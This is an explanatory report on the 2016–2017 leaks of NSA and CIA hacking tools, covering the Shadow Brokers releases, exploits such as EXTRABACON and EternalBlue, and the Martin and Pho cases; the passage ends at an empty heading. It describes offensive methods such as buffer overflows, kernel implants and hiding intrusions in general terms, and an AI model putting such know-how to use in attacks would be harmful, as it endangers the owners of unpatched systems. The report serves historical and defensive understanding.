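# Leaks of Offensive Cyber Tools from Government Custody, from the Shadow Brokers to Vault 7

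## What offensive cyber tools are and how agencies keep them

Offensive cyber tools are programs for breaking into other people's computer systems. Intelligence agencies use them to read a foreign government's files or follow a target's phone, and armed forces use them to support conventional operations or damage equipment. In 2016 and 2017, two American agencies lost collections of these tools. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. A developer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) passed his agency's tools to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents. Both agencies had kept the tools secret because such a tool becomes much less useful once an adversary knows how it works.

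### From a flaw to an operation

Breaking into a well-defended computer usually starts with a flaw in its software, though a target may instead give away a password by answering a fraudulent email. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make it do something its owner does not want, such as run an intruder's program. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched. The term also refers to an exploit that depends on such a flaw.

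*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government, estimates that finding a flaw in a widely used product and developing an exploit for it takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. Researchers read through the product's code, sometimes millions of lines, looking for small mistakes. When they find one, they must work out whether it lets them do anything useful, whether an exploit would work reliably or might alert the target, and whether it works on one version of the product or several. They must also test the exploit, and the product's maker may find and fix the mistake at any point in the process. A single exploit is enough less often than it used to be. On a modern corporate system, developers commonly have to link several into an "exploit chain", in which each one opens the way for the next.

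An exploit lets an intruder into a machine, but that access may end when the machine restarts. So the intruder installs an implant, a program that stays on the machine to keep access or collect data. Operators also need software to send the implant instructions and retrieve what it collects without the target noticing the traffic. An operation is the use of these tools against a chosen target, and it can run for years if nobody finds the implant.

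### Why the secret is the value

Once a maker learns of a flaw, it can issue a patch that stops the exploit from working on every machine where the patch is installed. An agency that wants to keep using an exploit therefore has to keep the flaw secret. Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* also gives a strategic argument for secrecy. If a government discloses a flaw that its adversary had missed, the adversary can protect itself while keeping its own undisclosed flaws in reserve. But secrecy also leaves the flaw open in the computers of the agency's own citizens. The US government weighs the two sides case by case in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

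The time a zero-day stays secret varies widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American policy research institute, studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits and found that they lasted an average of 6.9 years before public discovery. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter roughly a decade or longer, with no pattern that would let an owner predict which. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found much shorter median lifespans of 63 days for desktop software, 91 for phones and 510 for corporate network equipment.

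The figures differ largely because the two teams counted different things. Tierney and colleagues worked mostly from a public list of zero-days that defenders had caught in use, and they measured each flaw's lifetime from the last major software update, though the flaw may be older than that. Ablon and Bogart had private exploits, almost 40 percent of which were still unknown to the public. Their figure is probably the better guide to an agency's own stock, and if so, a stolen collection could still contain working exploits several years after the theft.

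An agency cannot be sure that it alone knows of a flaw. In RAND's data, outsiders find almost 6 percent of a given stockpile within a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data set is small and measures how often flaws become public. The data don't show how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which nobody outside such services can know. DeSombre Bernsen thinks such overlaps are growing more common because a few companies now make most of the products that everyone attacks.

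An exploit can remain useful after the maker releases a patch. Many owners install patches late or never, and even mature services still rely mainly on known exploits, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Publishing an exploit can therefore do harm long after the maker has fixed the flaw.

Replacing a lost tool is expensive. Tierney and colleagues estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons in working order for the US Marine Corps would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years, though they describe the cost inputs as rough. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher might sell a good flaw on the open market for $100,000, and that the government customer at the end of the supply chain might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it.

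Agencies keep more than their tools' code secret. The NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010) treats the fact that the agency breaks into computers as unclassified, but its specific targets, successes and capabilities as secret. A target that learns which tools the agency has can search its own machines for them and find operations that are still running.

Unlike a missile, an exploit can be stolen by copying a file. The original stays in place, still works, and gives its owner no sign that anyone else has a copy. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) dates the theft of the agency's tools to the spring of 2016, but the CIA did not realise what had happened until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and published nothing, the CIA might still not have known. Any list of known thefts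 is therefore probably incomplete, and most of the missing thefts were probably by thieves who wanted to use the tools quietly.

### Who holds the tools in the United States

At the NSA, the work belonged to a unit called Tailored Access Operations (TAO), whose roots go back to the early 1990s. It writes tools to fit particular foreign targets, and it helped to create Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear work. The security expert Bruce Schneier told FRONTLINE's *How the NSA’s Secret Elite Hacking Unit Works* (2014) that the agency seemed to reserve TAO for targets that were hard to reach by other means. Slides in The Intercept's *Tailored Access Operations 2007* show that one group chose and studied targets, another wrote the implants, and a Remote Operations Center carried out the intrusions, so many people handled a tool between its creation and its use. The NSA dissolved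 TAO as a separate office in a reorganisation that began in 2016, and its hackers later worked under the name Computer Network Operations. The agency revived the TAO name in 2026, according to The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*.

The CIA's counterpart is the Center for Cyber Intelligence. According to IOL, its developers looked for ways to break into hard-to-penetrate networks and to do things such as secretly switch on a target's camera. They wrote and stored their tools on an internal network called DevLAN.

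Neither agency makes all the tools it uses. The US government increasingly buys offensive tools from large defence contractors such as L3Harris and RTX, DeSombre Bernsen writes, and these firms pass part of the work to small specialist companies and individual researchers. Some customers pay a yearly fee for everything a company finds. Brokers often stand between the researcher and the buyer, so the buyer may not know who wrote an exploit, and the author may not know how many governments have it. About half of the zero-days that Google detected in use worldwide in 2023 and 2024 came from commercial vendors that sell to governments. Custody, the responsibility for holding a secret and controlling who can reach it, is therefore spread over many organisations, and an agency's security measures protect only the copies it holds.

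### The standard protections

Before the US government lets people handle classified material, it investigates their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and grants a clearance if it finds no serious objection. This is meant to keep out spies and people whom a foreign service could bribe or blackmail. A clearance rests on what investigators could learn at the time, and people change. It also does little to stop insiders, people with authorised access who take or disclose more than that access allows, because they have already passed the check.

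An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less protected networks. An attacker abroad has to get a person or a device across the gap to reach it, however good their exploits are. Agencies can air-gap the networks where developers write and store tools, but they cannot air-gap an operation, because it has to reach the target's network.

Compartmentation means dividing secrets so that each person can reach only those the job requires. It assumes that somebody will eventually betray the agency, and it limits how much that person can take. Developers tend to dislike it because they borrow from each other's code and the restrictions slow them down. After the Vault 7 leak, the CIA's task force recommended separating "knowledge, tools, and people" for zero-day exploits and offensive tools because it considered the threat to this material exceptional.

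Controls on removable media are meant to stop people from getting around an air gap by carrying data out on a thumb drive. An agency can disable USB ports, allow only registered drives, or require a second person to approve each transfer. The same rules make it harder to bring hostile software in.

Servers can also keep audit logs, which record who logged on, which files they opened or copied, and who changed the permissions. Logs let investigators reconstruct a theft afterwards, or notice one in progress if somebody reads them, but they do not block it. They are much less useful when several people share a password, because the log then shows the account and not the person. The US government has a separate instruction, CNSSI 1015, on audit for classified and other national security systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018) lists it among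 its references.

User activity monitoring records what each person does at the keyboard and screen so that an agency can detect misuse. A government directive of February 2014 requires it, and *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, a bulletin from the National Insider Threat Task Force, lists the minimum capabilities. An agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the full content of applications such as email and chat, follow a file even after someone renames or moves it, and tie each record to a named user. Software then looks for unusual behaviour, such as a developer copying an archive unrelated to current work. Monitoring can deter thieves who know about it and catch others, but only on networks where the agency has installed it, and the CIA had not installed it on DevLAN when its tools were taken from there in 2016.

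### Three ways out

An insider can take the tools, whether for money, out of a grievance, or just to keep working at home. Insiders can also take more than anyone else, because the access a developer needs for the job may include source code, manuals and old versions as well as finished programs. Every protection described above except the air gap is meant at least partly to stop insiders from taking tools.

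An outsider can steal the tools by breaking into a network. The agency's own network is the hardest to break into, so a sensible intruder looks for the same tools at a contractor, at a small supplier, or on the home computer of an employee who should not have had them there. Since 2022 North Korean hackers have repeatedly attacked independent researchers around the world to steal their exploits, according to DeSombre Bernsen, who calls the American government's response half-hearted at best.

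The target can capture a tool when an agency uses it. The agency has to send the exploit to a machine that the other side owns, where a careful defender can record the traffic, copy the implant and work out which flaw let it in. None of the six protections prevents this, since the tool leaves on the agency's own orders. That is one reason to use a zero-day only where a known exploit will not do. A defender who captures a tool this way usually gets one finished program, without the source code or the rest of the collection. The loss can be larger if operators have left a whole toolkit on a staging server, an outside computer from which they launch attacks. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities* gives a compromised staging server as one possible origin of the NSA leak, and an employee who left tools exposed on a remote computer as another. Both would count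 as losses in use, because the tools would have left the agency's network only for an operation.

Model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, are also files that a thief can copy without removing the originals, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. People ask whether states could keep weights secret for two reasons. The first is that calls for a "Manhattan Project for AI", described in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, bring to mind the secrecy of wartime Los Alamos. The second is that researchers at RAND think weights, unlike the know-how behind them, can be kept in one place and secured.

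## The Shadow Brokers releases of NSA tools, 2016–2017

The Shadow Brokers first posted on 13 August 2016 and kept releasing NSA files until the autumn of 2017. Nobody has publicly established whether they were a group or one person. Some releases were far more dangerous than others, depending mostly on whether the flaws were still unpatched and how many people ran the software.

### August 2016: firewall tools and an auction

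The Shadow Brokers posted their first message on Pastebin, GitHub and Tumblr, Motherboard reported. The group claimed to have hacked the Equation Group. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had coined that name in February 2015 for a hacking group that most experts identify with the NSA. The message linked to two encrypted archives. The Shadow Brokers gave away the password to one as a sample and put the other password up for auction.

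They also promised to publish more files for free if the bids totaled one million bitcoins. That was then worth about $568 million and was roughly a fifteenth of all bitcoins in existence. Early on, the bidding address had received five payments, the largest worth $22, according to Brave New Coin's *Hackers auction NSA cyber weapons for bitcoin*.

The free archive held nearly 300 megabytes of exploits, tools and scripts for attacking firewalls, which control what traffic may enter or leave a network. The newest file was dated October 2013, according to Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in 'ShadowBrokers' dump connects them to Equation malware*. A guest article for the security company Tripwire lists products from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet, WatchGuard and TopSec among the targets. If the file dates are right, some of these firewalls had been open to attack for about three years without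 their makers' knowledge.

### EXTRABACON

The leaked exploit EXTRABACON attacked Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA), a firewall for large organisations. Administrators often monitor such devices through SNMP, a protocol that lets a central computer ask each device for its status. Cisco's code for handling these requests contained a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess data carefully can make the device run the attacker's own instructions. Cisco (2016) confirmed that a specially built SNMP request could crash the firewall or give an attacker full control of it. Every version of the ASA software had the flaw, and Cisco had not known about it, so EXTRABACON was a zero-day when the Shadow Brokers published it.

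EXTRABACON worked only if the administrator had switched on SNMP for the part of the network from which the attack came, and the attacker also had to know a password called the community string. Many organisations allow SNMP only on an internal network reserved for administrators. Against them, the exploit was useful mainly to an intruder who was already inside and wanted to take over the firewall.

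Cisco learned of the leak on 15 August and published an advisory on 17 August, before it had a patch. Owners could restrict SNMP to a few trusted computers, change the community string, and load signatures that let intrusion detection systems recognise the attack. The first patches came out on 24 August, when the exploit had been public for at least eleven days. Cisco did not expect patches for some versions until 26 and 30 August. Organisations running old ASA software had to move to a newer major release to get the fix. Cisco never patched two discontinued products, the PIX firewall and the Firewall Services Module.

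The published code targeted older ASA versions. When a Cisco engineer tried it on a newer one, it crashed the firewall but did not give him control. Other people then adapted the exploit to newer versions, De Tomas Colatin notes. In May 2022, almost six years after the patch, the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to GCVE's *CVE-2016-6366* (2016).

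Other tools in the sample exploited flaws that Cisco had already fixed, or products it no longer supported. Cisco (2016) traced an exploit called EPICBANANA to a defect it had corrected in 2011, and issued an advisory so that customers would check their versions. JETPLOW, an implant, maintained access gained through EPICBANANA. BENIGNCERTAIN attacked PIX firewalls, which Cisco had stopped supporting in 2009. But while studying it, Cisco's researchers found a flaw in the company's current router software that let an attacker read the device's memory, and there was no workaround. The Hacker News (2016) reported that Fortinet, another firewall maker, had warned customers of a high-risk flaw that a tool called EGREGIOUSBLUNDER exploited.

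### Evidence that the tools were the NSA's

The group offered no technical proof of where the files came from. The Intercept (2016) published some on 19 August, using a top-secret draft NSA manual that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. The 31-page manual covers FOXACID, a system of servers that infected the computers of people whose browsers the NSA had diverted to them. SECONDDATE was one program for diverting browsers. The manual includes an instruction for operators to mark infections that came through SECONDDATE with the 16-character string "ace02468bdf13579". The same string appears in 14 of the leaked files, including one named SecondDate-3021.exe.

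The string consists of the sixteen hexadecimal digits, the even ones first and then the odd ones, so a different programmer could conceivably have typed it too. But the manual ties it to SECONDDATE, and it appears in the leaked code of a program with that name. The Intercept had not yet published the manual when the archive came out, so a forger would have needed access to Snowden's documents or the NSA's own. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought a coincidence was unlikely, and the security researcher Matt Suiche ruled it out.

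Kaspersky compared the leaked code with older Equation Group programs. Both use the published encryption algorithms RC5 and RC6, which repeatedly add a fixed number, 9E3779B9 in hexadecimal, while preparing the key. The Equation Group's code subtracts 61C88647 instead, which gives the same result in 32-bit arithmetic because the two numbers add up to 2³². Kaspersky found 347 instances of RC5 or RC6 code in the free archive, and most of the programs it compared used the same subtraction. It had seen this implementation of RC6 only in Equation Group programs, and it judged it unlikely that anyone had faked it in more than 300 files.

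A reader commented under the article that GCC, a widely used program for turning source code into machine code, makes the same substitution automatically. If so, the subtraction is better evidence of what software the programmers used than of who they were. The objection weakens Kaspersky's argument but doesn't defeat it, because the company also found the routines functionally identical and pointed to other rare features that they shared. A forger could also have known what to imitate, because Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* had described the group's particular use of RC5 before the leak. Even a perfect match would link the files only to the Equation Group, whereas the manual published by The Intercept links them directly to the NSA.

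Schneier (2016), in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak*, noted that some of the tools' names had already appeared in Snowden's documents. According to The Daily Dot, former NSA employees told reporters that the code looked genuine. The NSA did not answer The Intercept's questions. A forger would also have had to find an unknown flaw in Cisco's firewalls and write an exploit for it. This evidence makes a hoax very unlikely.

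It concerned only the first archive. The Shadow Brokers cryptographically signed many of their messages, so readers of later releases could check that the writer held the same key as before. Some of the later files also matched known Equation Group or NSA programs.

### October 2016 to January 2017: a server list and a farewell

The auction failed, and the group then announced that it would release the remaining files once the public had contributed 10,000 bitcoins, about $5.7 million at August's exchange rate. The group had received two bitcoins by the time of the Tripwire article.

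On 31 October the group published a second archive, "trickortreat", which Flashpoint described in *The Shadow Brokers "Trick or Treat" Leak Exposes International Stage Server Infrastructure*. The archive listed staging servers that the NSA had allegedly broken into and used for its operations, and included no exploit for a flaw that a vendor could patch. Researchers counted 352 internet addresses and 306 domain names in 49 countries, including 32 domain names ending in .edu and nine ending in .gov. The files dated from 2000 to 2010.

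The archive was more useful to the owners of those servers than to criminals. An organisation could look for its own addresses in the list, and since some of the machines were still infected, a few owners could find an intrusion that had lasted for years. It was less clear what they should look for on the machines, because the archive named implants such as STOICSURGEON and INCISION but did not include the programs themselves. Foreign governments could also compare the addresses with old network records and perhaps recognise past NSA operations, which patching could not undo. Time.Graphics' *Shadow Brokers*, a timeline that reposts press coverage, mentions a further leak around Black Friday in November.

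In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised unreleased Windows tools. emptywheel (2017), a national security blog, later counted 96 days between that notice and the tools' publication, long enough for the NSA to warn Microsoft. That month the group also posted what it called its final message, with another archive. According to Caudill, a security researcher who kept copies of every release, the archive included files that Kaspersky's antivirus software already recognised as EquationDrug, an Equation Group program for Windows. Users of that software therefore had some protection on the first day.

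### 8 April 2017: the archive nobody had bought

Three months later, the group published an open letter to President Trump that included the password to the archive it had failed to auction. The files contained exploits and implants for Linux, Solaris and other Unix-family systems, which are used mostly on servers. Caudill found much of the material old and of little interest, and vendors had long since patched many of the flaws.

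Some of the flaws were still unpatched. mnemonic (2017), a security company that catalogued the April tools, described EXTREMEPARR as a zero-day affecting versions 7 to 11 of Oracle's Solaris operating system. It could find no public record of the flaws that several other tools exploited. The administrator of an old mail server could therefore identify the program under attack without knowing whether a patch existed. By 13 April, Cisco was able to tell its customers that the new files contained nothing that affected its products.

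### 14 April 2017: the Windows tools

The most damaging release came next, on 14 April, Good Friday, when the Shadow Brokers posted three archives called Windows, Oddjob and Swift. The first contained exploits for Microsoft's operating system, along with FuzzBunch, a program that let an operator choose a target and an exploit and launch the attack from one place. An intruder could then install DoublePulsar, an implant that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where ordinary security software has trouble detecting it. Oddjob was a tool for building and controlling implants on Windows machines. The documentation also worried mnemonic, because it explained how to erase individual log entries, change file dates and stay hidden.

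Several exploits attacked SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers. That made them suitable for a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anybody opening an attachment. On the day of the release, Caudill and others thought that EternalBlue, which attacked SMB, was a zero-day against Windows 7. Then Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) came out the same day and gave the state of each exploit:

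| Exploit | What it attacked | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| ErraticGopher | SMB on Windows XP and Server 2003 | Before the release of Windows Vista |
| EclipsedWing | SMB | 2008 |
| EducatedScholar | SMB | 2009 |
| EmeraldThread | SMB | 2010 |
| EskimoRoll | Kerberos, the Windows network login system | 2014 |
| EternalBlue, EternalChampion, EternalRomance, EternalSynergy | SMB | March 2017 |
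| EnglishmanDentist | Exchange or Outlook mail | None; did not work on supported versions |
| EsteemAudit | Remote desktop on Windows XP and Server 2003 | None; did not work on supported versions |
| ExplodingCan | Version 6 of Microsoft's web server | None; did not work on supported versions |

So computers running a supported version of Windows with all the updates were safe from everything in the table, whereas Cisco's customers had been much more exposed the previous August. But four of the exploits relied on flaws that Microsoft had fixed only a month before, so the many owners who patch late were still vulnerable. Microsoft did not reveal who had told it about those four flaws. It had earlier said that only reporters had contacted it about the leaked material, but emptywheel inferred from the timing of the patches that the NSA had warned it.

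Owners of Windows XP or Server 2003 had no such option on 14 April. They could replace the system, disconnect it or block SMB traffic at the firewall, none of which is easy for, say, a hospital with a scanner that runs on Windows XP. *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), an alert from the US government agency CISA, identified software that Microsoft no longer supported as particularly at risk. The release also included EMPHASISMINE, which attacked IBM's Domino mail server through a flaw with no known fix, and mnemonic advised owners to switch off the affected mail service until IBM responded.

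Patching did not remove implants that intruders had already installed, so defenders also had to search their machines for DoublePulsar. At first, few security products recognised the leaked code. Chinese-speaking researchers and hackers were taking the tools apart by 15 April, according to Recorded Future's *Chinese and Russian Cyber Communities Dig Into Malware From April Shadow Brokers* (2017), and on 16 April mnemonic saw criminals use the exploits to spread ransomware. Scans had found DoublePulsar on about 15,000 machines by 20 April, and the reported number had passed 200,000 by 25 April, though better scanning may explain part of the rise.

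The third archive concerned SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Smaller banks often pay a company called a service bureau to run their connection. Suiche, in *ShadowBrokers*, read the files as a record of the NSA breaking into one such bureau, EastNets. They included a list of the banks that EastNets hosted, tools for extracting messages from its database, and operators' notes with passwords, system configurations and a step-by-step account of the intrusion. EastNets could change its passwords and rebuild its servers, but it could not make the details of its network secret again, and its client banks could do little except ask what the intruders had seen.

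### The monthly subscription

On 16 May 2017 the group advertised a "Data Dump of the Month" for paying members only, starting in June. According to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Group Linked To NSA Spy Leaks Threatens Sale of New Tech Secrets* (2017), the offer included zero-days for Windows 10, data from banks on the SWIFT network and data from the nuclear and missile programmes of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The group also claimed to hold about three-quarters of the US cyber arsenal, according to Unresolved's podcast episode *The Shadow Brokers*. Outsiders could not verify the contents of the offer or the size of the group's holdings.

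On 29 May the group emptied its bitcoin wallets and posted terms for payment in Zcash and Monero, two cryptocurrencies that make payments harder to trace. By September it accepted only Zcash, and buyers left a delivery address in the encrypted memo that goes with a Zcash payment. On 6 September it posted the files it claimed to have sent members since June, along with links for two more releases a month until November. It had uploaded everything to a file-hosting site at once, as emptywheel's *Shadow Brokers' Persistence* (2017) points out, so it did not have to go online again for each release and give the NSA another chance to trace it.

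Unresolved puts the subscription's early income at around $90,000. Some buyers told reporters anonymously that the tools were outdated and practically useless. Their complaints suggest the group had already given away its best material, though a buyer who had received a working zero-day would have had good reason not to say so.

The subscription was in one respect worse for defenders than the public releases. When the group published an exploit openly, the software's maker and security companies got it at the same time as attackers and could start on a patch or a signature. When the group released files only to subscribers, defenders who didn't pay had nothing to study. The best they could do was keep their systems up to date and hope that the advertised Windows 10 flaws did not exist.

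### The group's messages and possible motives

The group wrote in broken English that varied somewhat between posts. In its first message, it railed against "Wealthy Elites" who "run for president" and warned them that cyber weapons endangered their wealth and control (Hackett, 2016). In its April 2017 letter, "Don't Forget Your Base", the group claimed to have voted for Trump. It attacked his missile strike on a Syrian airbase that Russian forces also used, objected to Steve Bannon's removal from the National Security Council, and made racist proposals. Six days later, in the message accompanying the Windows tools, the group said that the previous week had been about helping people and that this week was about money.

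The group most often gave money as its motive. It held an auction, appealed for contributions and sold subscriptions. But the prices made little sense. Caudill valued the Windows exploits at $2 million or more, a tiny fraction of what the auction had demanded, and a broker in the established market would have bought them quietly. By publishing the tools for free, the group destroyed most of what it could have sold. Anyone able to steal and sort such tools probably understood this, so money may have been a secondary aim or a cover story.

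Another possibility is that a foreign intelligence service wanted to embarrass the NSA or send it a warning. Snowden argued at the time that rivals had often broken into NSA staging servers, but that none had publicly shown it before. In a tweet of 16 August 2016, reproduced by Know Your Meme, he wrote that circumstantial evidence pointed to Russia. The letter about Syria is consistent with that, because it came out the day after Trump announced the strike and treated Russia as a natural ally. But an American with far-right views, or somebody imitating one, could equally have written it. Caudill thought that another intelligence agency had probably captured the files, but saw a problem with a political motive. A service seeking political effect would have launched the SWIFT files dramatically, and the Shadow Brokers released them with hardly any fanfare.

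Several studies have examined the language of the Shadow Brokers' messages. In August 2016, a forensic linguist analyzed the errors in grammar and spelling for the security firm Taia Global to judge whether the author was a native writer of American English. The analysis was later reposted as Multa Verba's *Initial Linguistic Analysis of the Shadowbrokers Texts* (2017). According to Tripwire, Taia Global concluded that the messages were written by native speakers pretending not to be, and Sophos, a security company, had the same impression of the first message. But Taia Global's analysis was qualitative and assumed a single author. O'Brien (2019), in *The Shadow Brokers*, also noticed that the grammar followed a system, which seemed to change between posts and even within them. A native speaker could be a disgruntled American insider or someone employed by a foreign service.

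The group encouraged the idea that an insider was involved. In April 2017 it mocked Snowden as a technical-support contractor posing as an expert, counted itself among the real specialists, and boasted that it had been "operating in country" for months without the US government knowing. This may have been a slip by an insider, or an outsider's attempt to make NSA investigators suspect their own colleagues. The boast was easy to make and nobody could test it. De Tomas Colatin's entry on the case lists the purpose as unknown. A desire to humiliate the NSA best fits all the releases, since each one did so whether or not anybody paid, but both an insider with a grudge and a hostile state could have had that motive.

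## NSA workers who took tools home, and the unsolved source of the leak

Two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' first post, FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked at the NSA, at his home in Glen Burnie, Maryland. They suspected him of the leak and found a huge collection of classified material that he had been taking home for about twenty years, but no proof that he had shared any of it. In 2017 Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA developer, admitted that he too had kept classified files at home. Prosecutors charged neither man with the leak, and its source is still unknown.

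### Harold Martin

The FBI first suspected Martin because of Twitter messages he had sent hours before the first files appeared, in which he asked for a meeting and added "shelf life, three weeks". In an affidavit, the FBI noted that he had once had access to what appeared to be the same material, and a magistrate approved a warrant for his Twitter account. emptywheel's *Hal Martin Manages to Obtain a Better Legal Outcome than Reality Winner* (2018) quotes Judge Richard Bennett's later ruling upholding the warrant. Bennett thought the timing of the messages justified it, though they "could have had any number of innocuous meanings in another setting".

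The public version of the ruling redacts the recipient's name, and some readers concluded that Martin had been writing to the Shadow Brokers. emptywheel objected that the group opened its Twitter account only after posting the first files. Axios' *Kaspersky Lab helped nab alleged classified data thief* (2019) summarised a Politico report that the messages went to researchers at Kaspersky, who alerted the NSA. The timing is still a striking coincidence, and it is unclear what Martin wanted from the researchers.

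The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) describes the search of Martin's house and car. Agents took away six boxes of paper, along with dozens of computers and storage devices that held at least 50 terabytes. By the prosecutors' rule of thumb, that would be about 500 million pages, but they had not yet worked out how much was classified. The documents dated from 1996 to 2016. Many lay openly in his home office or in the back seat and boot of his car, which he parked in an open driveway. One was a top-secret plan for an operation against an enemy of the United States. Martin had no role in the operation or need to know about it, so compartmentation had failed as well as the controls on removing documents.

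Martin had worked since 1993 for at least seven private companies, which assigned him to several government agencies. Each assignment required a clearance, and he admitted stealing from the late 1990s onwards, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He therefore continued to be approved for clearance after he had started taking documents home.

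Martin told investigators that he had collected the material for his own education, and he was studying for a doctorate in information security management. Prosecutors did not believe him. They asked why he carried some of it in his car and had armed himself with ten guns. They also pointed to handwritten notes that explained basic terms as if for outsiders, and to a 2007 letter in which he called his colleagues "clowns" and threatened to expose them. But they were arguing for his detention at the time and had a strong incentive to make him look dangerous. Bennett, who sentenced him almost three years later, acknowledged that there was no evidence Martin had intended to pass anything on, DW reported. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) adds that officials never found proof that he had. These later findings are the better guide, because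 investigators had by then had time to go through the devices.

In February 2017 prosecutors charged Martin with twenty counts of willfully retaining national defence information, which is a crime under the Espionage Act even if the holder never shows the material to anyone. Before trial, Bennett excluded the four-hour interview in which Martin had admitted taking files home and explained how. Agents had handcuffed Martin and questioned him without reading him his rights, according to emptywheel. In March 2019 Martin pleaded guilty to one count under a deal for a nine-year sentence. Bennett imposed that sentence on 19 July 2019, with credit for the time since the arrest, and dismissed the other nineteen counts, according to the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Judgment in a Criminal Case* (2019).

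Prosecutors told the court that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised, and change or abandon the programmes it describes, even when there is no sign that an adversary has seen it. An agency can therefore lose some of its tools because of a hoard like Martin's, whether or not an adversary ever obtains it.

### Nghia Hoang Pho

Pho joined Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, as a developer in April 2006. From 2010 to March 2015 he took home classified material on paper and in digital form and kept it around his house in Ellicott City, Maryland, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*. Some of it was Top Secret. The department's statement mentions documents and writings but not hacking tools. Press reports do mention hacking tools, including an Ars Technica article that Packet Storm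 reposted as *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools*.

The former NSA worker told the court that he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion as he neared retirement, according to AP's *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). This may well be true, since prosecutors did not accuse him of spying and a developer who wants to get more done in the evening needs the code he is working on.

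Pho pleaded guilty in December 2017 to one count of willful retention, the same offence as Martin's, which carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors agreed to ask for no more than eight years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former NSA employee gets 66 months in prison for keeping classified information* (2018). In September 2018 Judge George Russell sentenced him to five and a half years.

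Martin took material for far longer and received the heavier sentence, but the Justice Department described more concrete damage in Pho's case. It said he had forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives and had made some of the intelligence agencies' capabilities unusable. The NSA may have been taking the usual precaution with stolen material, or it may have had reason to believe that somebody had obtained Pho's files.

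The Justice Department did not explain how the NSA caught him. Ars Technica reported that the agency found him in a sweep that followed the Shadow Brokers leaks. But the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story in October 2017 without naming him, had dated the discovery to the spring of 2016, before the group's first post. If the Journal was right, the NSA knew before the Shadow Brokers appeared that one of its developers had lost control of files.

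### The dispute over Kaspersky

According to the Wall Street Journal, hackers working for the Russian government took NSA material from the worker's home computer in 2015, apparently after noticing the files through the Kaspersky antivirus software on it. Days later the New York Times reported that the Americans had learned of this from Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and seen Russian government hackers using the company's software to search customers' computers for American secrets.

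This is technically plausible. An antivirus program must be able to read almost every file on a computer to find malicious software, and many send suspicious files back to the maker for analysis. Anyone who controlled the maker's systems, or could secretly use them, could search for a code name as easily as for a virus.

Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy and published the results of an internal investigation in the autumn of 2017. Its researchers had been studying the Equation Group, so its software scanned for that group's programs, and in 2014 it found some on a home computer in the United States. The software uploaded one of the detected files, a compressed archive, to the company. An analyst opened it, found source code and documents with classification markings, and told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered staff to delete the archive. The company said it had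 not shared the file with anyone.

The company offered another explanation for a theft. The computer's owner had installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office containing malware, and had apparently switched off the antivirus software to do so. The malware opened a back door through which a stranger could have taken files. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) dates the breach of Pho's machine to 4 October 2014, after he installed what looked like pirated Office software, but attributes the theft of the tools to Russian state-sponsored hackers.

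In both accounts, NSA files were on a home computer that was connected to the internet and ran Kaspersky's software. They differ on who got the files. Kaspersky's version explains the upload without espionage, since its software did what customers pay for. But outsiders cannot check whether the company deleted its copy, or whether Russian intelligence was reading its data without its knowledge. Kaspersky also had a strong commercial motive to deny everything, because the US government had just banned its products from federal computers. The News International's *Ex-NSA hacker sentenced to jail over alleged Kaspersky leak* traces the ban to Pho's case.

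The press version relies on anonymous officials. The two accounts also give different years, 2014 and 2015, so they may describe different events. The Justice Department's statements on Pho mention neither Russia nor Kaspersky, though prosecutors often leave out what intelligence agencies want to keep secret. It is well established that Pho exposed the files, but it is only possible, not proven, that Russia obtained them through Kaspersky.

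### What the NSA had fixed since Snowden

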